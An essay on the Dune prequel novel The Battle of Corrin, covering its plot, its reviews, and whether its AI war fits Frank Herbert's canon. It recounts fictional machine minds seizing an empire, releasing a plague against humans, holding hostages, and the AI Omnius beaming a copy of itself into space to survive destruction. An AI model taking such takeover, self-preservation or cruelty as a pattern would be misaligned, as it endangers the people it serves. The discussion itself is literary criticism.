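# Dune: The Battle of Corrin and the final defeat of Omnius

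## The novel and the war it concludes

*Dune: The Battle of Corrin* is a science fiction novel by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, published by Tor Books in 2004. It completes the Legends of Dune trilogy, after *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002) and *Dune: The Machine Crusade* (2003). The trilogy takes place more than 10,000 years before *Dune* (1965), the best-known novel by Brian Herbert's father, Frank Herbert. It follows a human revolt against Omnius, a computer mind with a copy on each planet it rules. The war is almost a century old when *The Battle of Corrin* begins. By the end, humans have destroyed the last copy of Omnius, on the planet Corrin, and a religious movement is outlawing "thinking machines". The Dune books use this term for artificial intelligence in both computers and robots.

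Frank Herbert wrote five sequels to *Dune* before he died in 1986. In 1997 Bantam Books made a $3 million deal with his son and Anderson for three prequels about the decades just before *Dune*, and *The Battle of Corrin* was the sixth novel the two wrote together. According to *SFFH on General Lists* (2004), a survey by the science fiction trade magazine Locus, the book appeared on five American bestseller lists in one week at the end of August, entering the New York Times list at number 10. It rose to number 9 in its second week and had slipped to 13 by Locus' 13 September survey. In November it was still first among hardcovers on Locus' own list.

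### Dune and the revolt in its past

*Dune* is set tens of thousands of years from now, in a feudal empire of many planets with starships and force fields but no computers. Its hero, Paul Atreides, is heir to a noble house that rules the desert planet Arrakis, the source of a drug called the spice, or melange. The rival House Harkonnen overthrows his family there, and Paul takes the imperial throne with the help of the planet's desert people, the Fremen. In this empire trained humans do the work of machines. Mentats calculate and analyse. The navigators of the Spacing Guild, which has a monopoly on space travel, guide ships with limited foresight they get from the spice. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, train body and mind to extremes and run a secret breeding programme. The empire relies on people instead of machines because of an ancient revolt, the Butlerian Jihad, which Frank Herbert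 mentions many times but never narrates. His fullest statement about it is an entry in the glossary of *Dune*, which Neo Encyclopedia Wiki reproduces. The entry defines the Jihad as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G. ("before Guild", so larger numbers are earlier years). The crusade's chief commandment survives in the empire's scripture, the Orange Catholic Bible: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

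Ten years before the first Legends of Dune novel, DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, argued that this half-hidden event explains most of the society *Dune* depicts. On his reading, the revolt brought technology to a halt, with an index of acceptable machines and higher mathematics largely confined to the Guild. This forced human minds to develop instead and produced three schools, the mentats, the Guild and the Bene Gesserit. He points to a scene in which Piter de Vries, the Harkonnens' mentat, scornfully tells the Baron that even he could outperform the old computers. Readers of *Dune* learn little more about the machines than this, so Brian Herbert and Anderson had almost the whole war to fill in. According to Dune Novels' page on *The Butlerian Jihad*, they worked from Frank Herbert's own notes.

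### How Omnius came to power

The story begins in the prologue of *The Butlerian Jihad*, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces. The prologue is written as a history by Princess Irulan, the daughter of the emperor whom Paul overthrows. In the last days of the Old Empire, she writes, most people let efficient machines perform their everyday tasks, and humanity lost its drive. A visionary named Tlaloc tried to rouse them and mostly failed, but a few misfits listened and decided to take over the empire. They named themselves after gods and heroes. Agamemnon was their general and Juno their tactician. Barbarossa, a programmer, turned the servile machines that were already everywhere in the empire into an army by giving their AI brains "certain human characteristics, including the ambition to conquer". Twenty rebels used these machines to conquer most of the known galaxy, and they called themselves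 the Titans. Some planets on the fringes held out and formed the League of Nobles.

Tlaloc died in an accident within ten years. His death frightened the other Titans, who wanted to rule for centuries, and one by one they had their brains moved into canisters that fit a variety of mechanical bodies, becoming what the books call cymeks. The Titans ruled for a hundred years, relying on increasingly sophisticated computers and robots to keep order. Then one of them, Xerxes, who wanted more time for his pleasures, gave his AI network too much access. The network seized his planet and then every other Titan world before the cymeks could warn one another. It named itself Omnius, made the Titans its unwilling servants, and held its planets, the Synchronized Worlds, for a thousand years.

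Irulan does not connect Barbarossa's reprogramming with the later coup, though a reader easily can. In this account, Barbarossa, a human, gave the machines the desire to conquer for his own purposes, and they had it for a century under human masters before any machine acted on it alone. Xerxes then removed the human supervision. Omnius took over an empire that humans had already conquered and machines already policed, so the change of ruler may not have been the worst event in the history of most of its subjects.

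The revolt begins with a crime by Erasmus, a robot whose mind is independent of Omnius and who studies human beings by experimenting on them, often by torture and vivisection. In *The Butlerian Jihad*, his prisoner Serena Butler, the daughter of the League's viceroy, gives birth to a son. Erasmus, who finds the child a distraction, removes Serena's womb and kills the boy in front of her. Human slaves on Earth rise up under Iblis Ginjo, a work leader whom the machines had trusted, and the League then destroys the planet and its copy of Omnius in a nuclear attack. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Machine Crusade* dates the holy war from the killing of the child. Serena and Iblis become the war's religious leaders, and the dead boy becomes its first martyr. Decades later, when people have grown tired of the fighting, Serena travels to Corrin and provokes Omnius into killing her too, so that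 her death will keep the war going.

### The timetable and the people

*The Battle of Corrin* begins 56 years after *The Machine Crusade*, according to Tor Publishing Group's synopsis, with the League slowly winning. Part one opens in 108 B.G. and runs from a plague that the machines release to the Great Purge, a nuclear attack that leaves Omnius with no planet but Corrin. Part two opens in 88 B.G., after a standoff of nearly twenty years, and leads to the battle of the title. The gap lets the League declare the Jihad over after the Purge, which fits the end date in Frank Herbert's glossary, while the last battle still comes two decades later. *The Dune Encyclopedia*, a 1984 companion volume, had already placed a Battle of Corrin in 88 B.G., but Dune Wiki describes that one as a two-hour space battle that settles which noble house will rule.

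The opening chapter, which Worlds Without End reprints on its page for the novel, follows Erasmus through his laboratory on Corrin. He strolls in a crimson robe past people strapped to beds, who are dying of the test version of the plague, and finds their behaviour amusing. Omnius might be satisfied with the extinction of humanity, but Erasmus would not be, since he wants to go on studying humans and has raised one of them as a son: "They couldn't all be killed. Just most of them." The ending will depend on this difference between the two machine minds. The virus is largely the work of a human captive, the geneticist Rekur Van, because no computer could have thought of anything so destructive. As with Barbarossa, the novel traces the machines' worst conduct to a person.

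The son is Gilbertus Albans. Erasmus took him from the slave pens as a child to settle a bet with the Omnius on Corrin, after claiming he could raise a human to be as orderly as a machine. Seventy years later, the robot cuts up other people without a qualm, but he plainly loves Gilbertus and calls him his Mentat.

The central figure on the human side is Vorian Atreides, the supreme commander. His father, the Titan Agamemnon, gave him an unnaturally long life, and he grew up serving the machines. He changed sides when he learned about the murder of Serena's child, and has been fighting since the start of the war. His protégé Abulurd, a younger officer, was born a Butler but takes back the name of his grandfather, Xavier Harkonnen. Xavier once commanded the human forces beside Vorian, and he died flying a ship into a sun with Iblis Ginjo on board after discovering Iblis's part in a trade in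 stolen organs. The public never learned of Iblis's crime and remembers him as a martyr and Xavier as a traitor, so Abulurd sacrifices a lot by taking the Harkonnen name. Vorian tells him the truth and promises to help clear the name once they have won.

Rayna Butler, Serena's great-grandniece, has no military role. The plague kills her parents and nearly kills her. When she recovers, she says Serena has appeared to her in a vision, and she begins to smash machines, including harmless ones and medical equipment the sick badly need. A mass movement forms around her. The 2004 novel makes Rayna the author of the commandment, which appears in Frank Herbert's glossary as a line of scripture without a speaker.

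Much of the book tells the origins of the institutions of *Dune*. Raquella Berto-Anirul, a doctor and a granddaughter of Vorian, survives a poisoning on the planet Rossak by changing the poison inside her body. This gives her access to the memories of her ancestors, and she founds what will become the Bene Gesserit. Norma Cenva, an inventor, seals herself in a tank of spice gas to find out why ships that fold space keep getting lost. She mutates horribly and emerges as the first navigator. On Arrakis an old man named Ishmael loses a duel with his stepson, who wants to profit from the spice trade, and leads the faithful into the deep desert, where their descendants will be the Fremen. Faykan Butler, Abulurd's brother, renames himself Corrino after the battle and begins the line of emperors. Vorian exiles Abulurd for cowardice at Corrin, and Abulurd's sons grow up believing that the Atreides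 robbed and then murdered their father, which starts the feud that drives the plot of *Dune*. All this makes the novel's world very small, because a handful of related people set up ten thousand years of history within a few decades. The great schools also begin while Omnius is still in power, and the first mentat is a robot's pupil, whereas DiTommaso had understood the schools as a response to life without machines.

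### Reception

Publishers Weekly, in *The Battle of Corin* (2004), a notice of 16 August that misspells the title, called the book a "spicy conclusion" that "Dune addicts will happily devour". The notice is mostly plot summary, but it credits the book with taking up all the themes of the original, from religion and politics to ecology and the power of myth, and says that these "exhaustively prepare the way" for Frank Herbert's novel. The magazine had been warmer about *The Butlerian Jihad* in 2002, praising plotting and philosophical musings "that would make the elder Herbert proud". A year later it called *The Machine Crusade* "bloated but occasionally brilliant" and complained that overlong battles had crowded out better material, such as the relationship between Erasmus and his human son. *The Battle of Corrin* also has many battles, but it finally gives that relationship a large part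 in the story.

An October 2005 post on a Harvard blog, *Dune: The Battle of Corrin* (2005), summarised the plot as a list of who kills whom, added that "a great time is had by all", and found the book "a bit overwhelming" but entertaining for anyone who already knew the novels or the screen versions. The British magazine Focus, quoted on Hachette's page for the novel, similarly called it "oddly compelling" if you are familiar with the Dune universe. Neither reviewer recommends the novel to newcomers, and the condition in the Focus quote is more informative than the praise because publishers choose such lines to sell books.

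John Snider, who reviewed for the webzine SciFi Dimensions, found the trilogy's AI characters "cartoonish" and "little different than Harkonnens with metal faces". This criticism fits Erasmus, a vain sadist with a taste for fine clothes, better than it fits Omnius, a single ruler who exists in hundreds of copies that must be kept in agreement.

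## How Omnius fights, and why it loses

Omnius exists in many copies because the machine empire is too large for one computer to run. According to BreezeWiki, a mirror of the Dune fans' encyclopedia, update ships keep the copies in step by carrying recent versions of Omnius from world to world. Each version is stored in a sphere of gel circuitry, the material that machine brains are made of in these books. When a sphere arrives, the local copy absorbs what the others have experienced since the last visit. The copies rank as equals, except for one called Omnius Prime. Dune Wiki's *Omnius Prime* describes this copy as "first among equals", with authority over exploration and foreign policy. The copy on Earth held the title first, and the copy on Corrin took it over when the League destroyed Earth.

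This makes Omnius very hard to kill. An attacker who destroys one copy gains a planet and erases only what that copy had learned since its last update. Any surviving copy can send out replacements, so humans have to reach every copy before one can do so. Even after the League's long advance, a few hundred machine worlds remain.

Omnius's weak point is how its copies are updated, because the update ships travel faster than light but still take time. The copies are always a little out of date with one another, and they drift apart. The Earth copy put up with Erasmus and his theories, while the Corrin copy had no patience with him and could be erratic, even paranoid. In 203 B.G. the copy on Giedi Prime, which the machines had just captured, sent probes into unexplored space to found new colonies. The League soon retook the planet, and no other copy ever learned about the probes.

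The spheres also leave Omnius open to attack. In *The Machine Crusade*, Vorian plants a computer virus in update spheres and lets Seurat, the robot captain he used to fly with, deliver them without knowing it. The virus does great damage because each copy of Omnius is supposed to absorb whatever the spheres contain. The League also has ships that fold space and arrive almost instantly, which Omnius lacks. With enough of these ships, humans could hit many planets before news of the first attack reached the others.

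Omnius has at least one built-in restriction. Barbarossa, who programmed the Titans' machines, included rules that stopped them from harming the Titans, but he gave nobody else this protection. The Titans therefore survived the coup, and during the Jihad they broke away and fought Omnius independently.

### The plague

By the time *The Battle of Corrin* begins, the League is destroying robot warships as fast as the copies of Omnius can build them, and Omnius wants another way to win. In the novel's first chapter, reprinted in BingeBooks' *Dune the Battle of Corrin* (2007), the machines' simulations predict that a fast epidemic would kill human populations, soldiers included, and leave their infrastructure and resources intact for Omnius to use. Yorek Thurr, a human traitor, suggests the idea. Rekur Van and Erasmus then develop an RNA retrovirus and test it on prisoners. It directly kills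 43% of its victims, which makes it the deadliest virus in recorded history, though the chapter calls the figure "not at all perfect".

Omnius sends the virus to the League's planets in capsules. Billions die, and the League can barely defend itself. But more than half of the infected survive, and the survivors find that spice strengthens resistance to the disease and stops its progress in some people who already have it. Prospectors rush to Arrakis to get more. Omnius learns none of this and goes on to the next stage of its plan as if the plague were still working.

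In the first chapter, Erasmus doubts that even the worst epidemic could wipe out the humans, because they have a talent for overcoming adversity by "unorthodox means". He wishes machines could learn to do the same.

### The Great Purge

Omnius next gathers most of the warships that guard its planets and sends them against Salusa Secundus, the League's capital. Vorian realises that Omnius's planets are now almost undefended. He proposes to leave the fleet alone and use space-folding ships to drop nuclear weapons on every Synchronized World before Omnius can call its warships home.

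The drive that makes this possible is unreliable, and about 10% of the ships disappear at each jump. Suppose that 100 ships each have to make seven jumps (both numbers are invented for illustration). About 90 would be left after the first jump, 81 after the second and 48 after the seventh, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. A crew would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving the mission. Those odds are too poor for carrying passengers, but the plan can still work if the commander accepts the losses. If ships travel in groups of ten, their losses are independent and one ship can destroy a planet, the chance that at least one of the ten survives all seven jumps is 1 − 0.52^10, or more than 99%.

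The crews were a small share of the dead. The bombs turned each planet to slag and left no survivors on most of them, killing billions of people, including the slaves the Jihad had set out to free. Omnius's plague, by comparison, killed fewer than half of the people it infected. When the League bombed Earth at the start of the war, Omnius had at least already ordered the extermination of the slaves there, but it had given no such order on the worlds destroyed in the Purge.

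The attack can be defended on the grounds that the League had no time for anything else. The machine fleet was on its way to a capital weakened by plague, any surviving copy of Omnius could have rebuilt the others, and an evacuation would have given the plan away. This may well be enough to justify the attack, but it assumes that the League had the right to sacrifice the slaves. In an epigraph to Herbert and Anderson's *Die Schlacht von Corrin*, the German edition of the novel, Serena Butler tells the Jihad's council to record everyone who has died in the revolt as a hero, and not to call the billions slaughtered by the machines victims or even casualties. By this rule, a slave whom the League burned to death on a machine world is also a hero, and the records need not mention that the League was responsible.

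The copy of Omnius on Corrin survives because Vidad, a cogitor (a human philosopher who lives on as a disembodied brain), travels there and warns it. Omnius recalls the fleet in time to defend itself, and the League has too small a force left to break through.

### Twenty years around Corrin

The League cannot destroy the last copy of Omnius, so it traps the copy on Corrin by surrounding the planet with satellites. Their scrambler field destroys the gel-circuitry brain of any thinking machine that tries to leave. For almost twenty years, most people are content to keep Omnius contained.

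Omnius stops being a single mind on Corrin when two more copies arrive after the Purge. Thurr brings one from Wallach IX, where he had tampered with it to hide his own activities, and Seurat brings the other on his old update ship. The Corrin copy would ordinarily absorb both, but it refuses because it fears they carry a virus like the one Vorian once planted. Vorian's sabotage thus still divides the machines decades after the original attack. The Corrin copy has also decided that it is God, partly because of projections Erasmus ran for it.

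The newcomers are nicknamed SeurOm and ThurrOm after the people who brought them. SeurOm wants to colonise twenty or more planets outside the League and rebuild the empire from there, but cannot explain how to get past the satellites. ThurrOm wants to throw the whole fleet at the blockade, hoping some ships survive, and admits that failure would leave Corrin open to nuclear bombardment. After a fierce fight the two overthrow the Corrin copy, so the Omnius that humans destroy in the last battle is apparently not the one that released the plague. According to Dune Wiki's *Central Spire*, the two then stripped the decorations and attempts at artwork from the tower where the Corrin copy had lived.

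Thurr also finds a way through the satellites. Their field only harms advanced machine minds, so he suggests sending out machines too primitive for it to affect. These reach Salusa Secundus and Rossak and do limited damage. The attacks cannot free Omnius, and they remind a reluctant public that the machines on Corrin are still dangerous. Vorian, who has just killed the last three Titans, including his own father, uses his prestige and the public's alarm to persuade the League to finish the war.

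### The hostages and the last battle

When the League's fleet arrives, two million captives are in orbit between it and the planet, held in cargo containers that will explode if the fleet advances. The machines call this barrier the Bridge of Hrethgir, after their contemptuous word for humans. In most accounts Erasmus sets it up, but according to the German edition's blurb, Omnius gives the order.

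Omnius has little reason to expect two million hostages to stop Vorian, who planned the Purge, which killed billions of captives in order to destroy the machines. Vorian decides that the hostages are a necessary loss and orders the fleet forward. He can argue that the war will start again if Omnius survives, and the recent raids have shown that the satellites will not contain Omnius forever.

Vorian's protégé Abulurd refuses to accept this. Abulurd's position is stronger than it looks, because the League does not have to attack that day. The raids did little harm, the machines have been stuck on one planet for two decades, and the League could first look for a way to free the captives. The two men quarrel until Vorian relieves Abulurd of his command and confines him to quarters. Abulurd then disables the entire fleet's weapons in a last attempt to save the hostages.

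Erasmus has already switched off the explosives without either man knowing, so the people in the containers survive. Abulurd's sabotage therefore saves nobody, and many people die because the fleet has to fight its way in without its main weapons and uses most of its nuclear warheads on the robot defenders. Vorian calls Abulurd a coward and banishes him, but given what Abulurd knew, he was trying to prevent two million deaths. Vorian's order would have killed the hostages if Erasmus had not interfered, so their survival is very weak evidence that Vorian was right to give it.

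Mercenaries from the planet Ginaz finish the battle on the ground. They owe much of their skill to Chirox, a fighting robot captured and reprogrammed by humans that had trained Ginaz's warriors for generations. Before they destroy Omnius, it transmits a copy of its whole mind into deep space as a radio signal. The act is desperate, because the signal will probably fade before it reaches anything that can receive it, but a later novel uses it.

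### Erasmus

Erasmus can interfere with the trap because his mind is independent of Omnius. Synchronisation with Omnius would erase a robot's memories and experience, and Dune Wiki's *Independent robot* explains that a few machines, such as ship captains, are exempt. Erasmus became an individual by accident, when he was lost in a crevasse for years with nothing to do but think. No copy of Omnius reads his thoughts, so he can keep secrets. On Earth he bet the local Omnius that he could turn loyal human servants against the machines. One of these servants, Iblis Ginjo, soon led the slave revolt. After the Earth copy was destroyed, Erasmus was the only machine who knew the details of the bet, and he never told the copy on Corrin.

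Erasmus calls his work research. In the first chapter his subject is Rekur Van, who fled to the machines when the League discovered that his people, the Tlulaxa, were running organ farms. Erasmus cut off Van's arms and legs to make him easier to manage, and grafted them onto two laboratory assistants. He calls Van "Stump", has one of the assistants feed him with his own former hands, and sometimes provokes him into a rage just to observe the result. He also holds out hope that the limbs might grow back. He thinks it would be nice to teach the four-armed assistant to juggle, because Gilbertus might find it amusing.

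The juggling puts Erasmus's cruelty and affection in the same thought, and he has never seen a conflict between them. He raised Gilbertus by much the same methods he uses on Van. According to Dune Wiki's *Gilbertus Albans*, he picked the wildest boy in the pens, drugged him for the first few years, tried kindness and rewards without success, and then switched to strict supervision and punishment. Gilbertus learned to remember everything he saw, calculate like a computer and follow several lines of thought at once. He also came to regard Erasmus as his father. When Gilbertus was about 20, Erasmus gave him a life-prolonging treatment without asking Omnius. Erasmus had already won the bet that led him to raise the boy, so he did this for Gilbertus or for himself.

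The crisis comes about because Van, when he defected, brought the machines cells from which to clone Serena Butler. Erasmus, who remembers his conversations with the real Serena, is disappointed that the clone has none of her memories or passion, but Gilbertus becomes infatuated with the clone. At the last battle she is among the hostages, and he sneaks into the container to be with her. Erasmus learns that his son will die if the trap goes off, and he disables it.

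Erasmus understands that humans are going to rule the universe, and he advises Gilbertus to teach them to "think efficiently". Gilbertus escapes with the robot's memory core and later founds the school for mentats. *Mentats of Dune* (Herbert and Anderson, 2014) shows Gilbertus decades later, still hiding the core at the school and secretly taking its advice while fanatics hunt for any trace of thinking machines.

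### What defeats Omnius

Erasmus's choice saves the two million hostages, but it matters less to the outcome of the war. Vorian had already ordered the advance, so the League would probably still have attacked if the explosives had gone off and killed the hostages. The trap could only have saved Omnius if the explosion had crippled the fleet or made the survivors too afraid to continue. It might have done so, given what Abulurd was willing to do to prevent it, but by this point Omnius had only one planet left.

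Omnius lost its other worlds through its own mistake. It emptied them because it wrongly thought the League was too sick to strike back and did not know how quickly human ships could move. Every copy of Omnius worked from the same information, so none was likely to object. If it had kept even a modest guard at each world, the Purge's depleted groups of ships would have had to fight for every target. Omnius also depended on humans for ideas. The plague, the warning about the Purge and the raids through the satellites all came from people. The narrator remarks that only a human could have thought of the plague. This is meant as a comment on human depravity, but it also describes Omnius's military weakness.

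The mistake would have done Omnius no harm if the League had been unwilling to accept the deaths needed to exploit it. The Purge needed crews who would keep jumping while a tenth of them vanished each time, and a commander who would kill billions of captives. It is fair to call the crews' deaths a sacrifice, but the word is a euphemism for the deaths of the captives, who did not volunteer.

Omnius is a fairly simple threat. It wants a galaxy in machine order, says so, and will kill whoever is in the way. The League knows it is dangerous and only has to work out how to reach all of its copies. Erasmus is harder to judge and a more interesting character. He is curious, can be good company, and comes to love his son, Gilbertus, but the love does not give him a conscience. He shows no sign of regretting the people he has cut up, and he spares the hostages because Gilbertus is in one of the containers.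 If Gilbertus had stayed on the planet, Erasmus would presumably have let the other two million die.

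## Is this the war Frank Herbert described?

Many admirers of Frank Herbert's six novels think Omnius doesn't fit with them. They believe the revolt in Herbert's books was against the habit of letting machines think for people, and that his son and Anderson replaced it with a war against a computer that wants to rule the galaxy. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues this at length in *Dune notes*, a web page that goes through the original books passage by passage.

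### The critics' passages

In *Dune*, a Bene Gesserit elder explains the revolt to the young Paul Atreides by saying that people once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of becoming free, but this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In the novel's appendix on religion, the masses overthrow "the god of machine-logic" during two generations of chaos and adopt a new principle, "Man may not be replaced." It also mentions religions whose followers had spilled the blood of billions. The slave-owners in these passages are human, and many of the killers apparently are too.

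The later books are more explicit about motives. In *Children of Dune* (1976), Paul's son Leto, who has inherited his ancestors' memories, relives part of the Jihad. He hears a preacher tell a congregation that humans must set their own guidelines, and that "We dump the things which destroy us as humans!" Branwen finds this an odd sermon for people whom robots are trying to exterminate, because complaints about guidelines would not rally the survivors of a massacre. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto, who rules the empire for thousands of years, says the Jihad's target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He explains that humans had set the machines to usurp their sense of beauty and the selfhood they need to make judgments. In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), Odrade, who leads the Bene Gesserit, realises that "mob motivation" drove the Jihad.

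Outside his fiction, Frank Herbert also dismissed the idea of a computer takeover. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, his 1980 guide to home computers, he calls it a scare story that makes "good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen". He blames the way people use their tools, and "the beliefs we invest in them". This is good evidence of what he expected from real computers, but weaker evidence of what he would put in a novel, since he could write about a takeover for its drama without expecting one to happen.

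The prequels account for the elder's speech in *Dune* better than their critics usually acknowledge. The Titans, who used an idle empire's own machines to conquer it, fit her description almost exactly. But they lost power a thousand years before the Jihad. If the Jihad was a war against Omnius, her explanation of it covers only the Titans' earlier conquest and leaves out Omnius.

### Alia's wish for a machine

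Branwen's most ambitious argument concerns Paul's sister Alia, the regent in *Children of Dune*, who has ancestral memories like Leto's. She has begun to doubt her husband, the mentat Duncan Idaho, and longs for "a compliant machine" in his place because "You could never distrust a machine."

Branwen's ten-step argument starts from Alia's memory of the Jihad. If Omnius had existed, she would remember a powerful artificial intelligence that enslaved humanity and tried to destroy it. A machine able to replace a mentat would also be a powerful artificial intelligence, so she would have to believe both that such machines can turn on people and that they never do. Branwen calls this absurd and concludes that Omnius did not exist.

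The premises are even stronger than Branwen makes them. In the prequels, the Atreides descend from Vorian, who grew up serving Omnius, and Alia's Harkonnen ancestors include Abulurd, who was at Corrin, so hardly anyone in the empire should have better memories of the war. The last step is weak because people do hold contradictory beliefs, and Alia can have a memory without consulting it every time she is angry with her husband. At this point in the book, the personality of her dead grandfather, Baron Harkonnen, is also gradually taking her over, and she is a poor judge of whom to trust.

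The passage suggests that Frank Herbert had nothing like Omnius in mind when he wrote it. If he had pictured the Jihad as a war against a genocidal computer, he would probably have drawn attention to the irony. Still, the passage does not show that Omnius is impossible.

### Passages that favour the prequels

The glossary of *Dune* lists "conscious robots" among the crusade's targets, separately from computers and thinking machines, so Frank Herbert's distant past included machines with minds. The prequels add that these machines ruled and fought back, which is a big addition but doesn't contradict the glossary.

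A passage about a fencing machine in *Dune Messiah* (1969) includes the line "Once, they'd been guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains." "They" more naturally means machines of that kind, which used to have computer brains. On this reading, the line shows only that artificial intelligence existed before the Jihad, which nobody disputes. Branwen instead takes "they" to mean humanity and argues that "guided" would be a grotesque understatement if Omnius had been in charge.

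*God Emperor of Dune* has machines much closer to Omnius. Leto shows Siona, a young rebel descended from his own family, a future in which "seeking machines" close in on people cowering in burrows, amid the smell of blood and entrails. He has planned his whole reign to prevent this future. Elsewhere in the book, he thinks about how engineers on the planet Ix are trying to build hunting weapons that guide themselves and adapt. Even *Dune notes* reads the vision as machines hunting humanity to extinction, so Frank Herbert was clearly willing to put such machines in a Dune novel. But they belong to a possible future, and humans are the ones trying to build them, so the vision is a poor guide to what happened in the Jihad.

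He had also written about a superhuman computer. *Frank Herbert* (O'Reilly, 1981) discusses *Destination: Void* (1966), in which the crew of a failing starship must make its computer conscious to survive. The mission's planners have sabotaged the ship to force them to try. The crew succeed, and discover that they have made a kind of god. O'Reilly links the novel to Herbert's belief that people who use science to hide from the unknown turn it into a religion, "whose false god inevitably turns on his worshippers". Frank Herbert could thus easily have imagined a mind like Omnius, but he was most interested in why people would want to make one. The prequels deal with that question quickly, through the laziness of the Old Empire and of Xerxes, and then devote three long novels to the war.

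### What the novel takes from the appendices

Brian Herbert and Anderson are careful with the facts in the appendices and glossary of *Dune*, and they keep the dates of the Jihad. Frank Herbert's glossary includes a Battle of Corrin, in 88 B.G., which gave the imperial House Corrino its name. In his appendix on the noble houses, the Baron descends from Abulurd Harkonnen, an officer banished for cowardice after that battle. Even the sorceresses of the planet Rossak, who become the Bene Gesserit in the 2004 novel, have a basis in the appendix on religion, where the early Bene Gesserit are "banding the sorceresses".

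Abulurd is the novel's best use of this material. Frank Herbert gave him a single phrase. Brian Herbert and Anderson imagined a man who was officially judged a coward for trying to save two million hostages, and both the record and the story behind it are believable.

The prequels changed the battle much more. In the glossary, as in *The Dune Encyclopedia*, it settles which house will rule and involves no machines. DiTommaso notes that House Corrino won its ascendancy with the Sardaukar, the emperors' elite soldiers. Frank Herbert's Battle of Corrin therefore looks like a fight between humans over a throne, and the prequels invented the last stand of Omnius.

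Some other details are hard to reconcile with the prequels. In the appendix on religion, delegates of the great faiths meet on an island on Old Earth soon after the Jihad to write the Orange Catholic Bible, but in the prequels the League has already destroyed Earth with nuclear weapons. The Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses, has a "2,000-year record of meeting" by this time, while the League of Nobles is only about 1,200 years old. A reader can reconcile these accounts by supposing that the delegates met in a sealed shelter and that the Landsraad's record includes some earlier council of the Old Empire. Frank Herbert was not strict about such details himself, since his "two generations of chaos" last 93 years in the glossary.

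### Three Butlers and a mob

Many readers take the word "Butlerian" as a tribute to the English writer Samuel Butler. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler suggested that machines were evolving and might one day replace humans as the dominant species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machines long ago, and translates the book that explains why. The people of Erewhon were persuaded by an argument about what machines might become, not provoked by an attack. That history is much closer to the critics' idea of the Jihad than to the war against Omnius.

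The fiction has two rival Butlers. *The Dune Encyclopedia*, which the literature professor Willis McNelly compiled with 43 other contributors, names the revolt after Jehanne Butler, a priestess trained by the Bene Gesserit. Neo Encyclopedia Wiki recounts that she wakes from childbirth to hear that her baby was malformed and that the hospital has aborted it. She later learns that the child was healthy and that the hospital's director, the first self-programming computer on her planet, was responsible. In the prequels, the Butler is Serena, whose war also starts when a machine kills her child. The stories are similar enough that SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe* confuses them and credits the encyclopedia with part of the prequels' account.

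Jehanne's computer could kill her child only because people had put it in charge of a hospital. Although the machine does harm on its own initiative, her story keeps Frank Herbert's point about handing over one's judgment. Serena, by contrast, is the prisoner of a robot whose kind conquered humanity's planets a thousand years earlier, and nobody in her generation chose to be ruled by machines.

The 2004 novel comes closest to Frank Herbert in its story of Rayna Butler. A sect called the Martyrists, who worship Serena, her dead son and Iblis Ginjo, takes up Rayna's mission of smashing machines. Her followers smash even medical equipment, yet still travel in spaceships. They outlast the war and are responsible for the commandment and for the laws that make building a thinking machine punishable by death, and sometimes torture. In *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012) their successors threaten the emperor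 and the new schools. Medical equipment is no military threat, so people who smash it are attacking something like Leto's "machine-attitude". They also treat Iblis, a criminal, as a saint, which fits Frank Herbert's lifelong suspicion of hero worship.

But Rayna's movement begins only after almost a century of fighting, whereas in *Chapterhouse: Dune* the mob drives the Jihad. Branwen argues that people who are fighting to survive do not need mob motivation at all. This goes too far, since the League tires of the war until Serena's martyrdom revives it. Fervour keeps people fighting in the prequels' Jihad and shapes the peace, but the original grievance is still slavery under Omnius.

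### The notes

Brian Herbert and Anderson's main defence is that they worked from Frank Herbert's papers. In a 2004 Amazon interview, which Branwen reproduces, Brian Herbert recalls that the estate's attorney phoned years after his father's death about two keys to safe-deposit boxes. The boxes contained notes for "Dune 7", the planned sequel to *Chapterhouse: Dune*. Anderson adds that Brian then cleared out his garage and found boxes marked "Dune Notes", and that they used a lot of this material for their House books, the three prequels set just before *Dune*. We therefore learn little about the Jihad from this.

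Anderson had been slightly more specific in a July 1999 interview quoted in *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*, a collection of the authors' statements. He mentioned a complete outline for Dune 7 and thousands of pages of other notes, including "some back-history on the Butlerian Jihad". This supports the claim on Dune Novels that the trilogy draws on Frank Herbert's notes. But "some back-history" could mean a few names and dates, and Anderson also said that he and Brian "had to create a lot".

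Frank Herbert's notes very probably exist, though accounts of them have varied. Anderson spoke of more than three thousand pages in 2004 and more than a thousand in 2005, and by 2009 Brian Herbert remembered finding them in an attic instead of a garage. Sceptics quote Frank Herbert's remark that the story of *Dune* "was all in my head until it appeared on paper", but he was talking about one book, and the remark cannot be literally true, because outlines and handwritten notes for *Dune* survive. It is harder to tell whether Omnius is in the notes, and neither interview settles it.

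McNelly (1999) told a different story in a post to a Dune newsgroup. He wrote that he had proposed to Frank Herbert that they write a novel about the Jihad together, and that before Herbert died, he had agreed with McNelly's outline and first chapter. The novel would have followed the encyclopedia, with Jehanne instead of Serena. McNelly was a close friend of Herbert's and gave his eulogy, so the conversations are quite plausible. But he admitted that they had often discussed the book by phone and that he had nothing in writing from Herbert. He also had a stake in the matter, because the Herbert estate would not let him reprint the encyclopedia.

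If McNelly's memory was accurate, Frank Herbert was happy with a Jihad that had no Omnius in it. The official Dune website later published a letter, credited to Brian Herbert, Anderson and McNelly, that placed the encyclopedia in an "alternate" universe. The letter also said that the new novels drew on Frank Herbert's notes and the authors' own imaginations. It establishes which version the copyright holders recognise, but not what Frank Herbert intended.

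### Omnius returns

The quarrel grew sharper when Brian Herbert and Anderson wrote their own version of Dune 7 as *Hunters of Dune* (2006) and *Sandworms of Dune* (2007). *Chapterhouse: Dune* ends with an old couple, Daniel and Marty, tending their garden and talking about a ship that has just escaped their net. They seem to be Face Dancers, artificial shape-shifters, who have outgrown their makers. *Hunters of Dune* reveals that they are Omnius and Erasmus, who again rule a machine empire after a receiver picked up Omnius's last signal from Corrin. In *Sandworms of Dune*, they go to war with humanity again.

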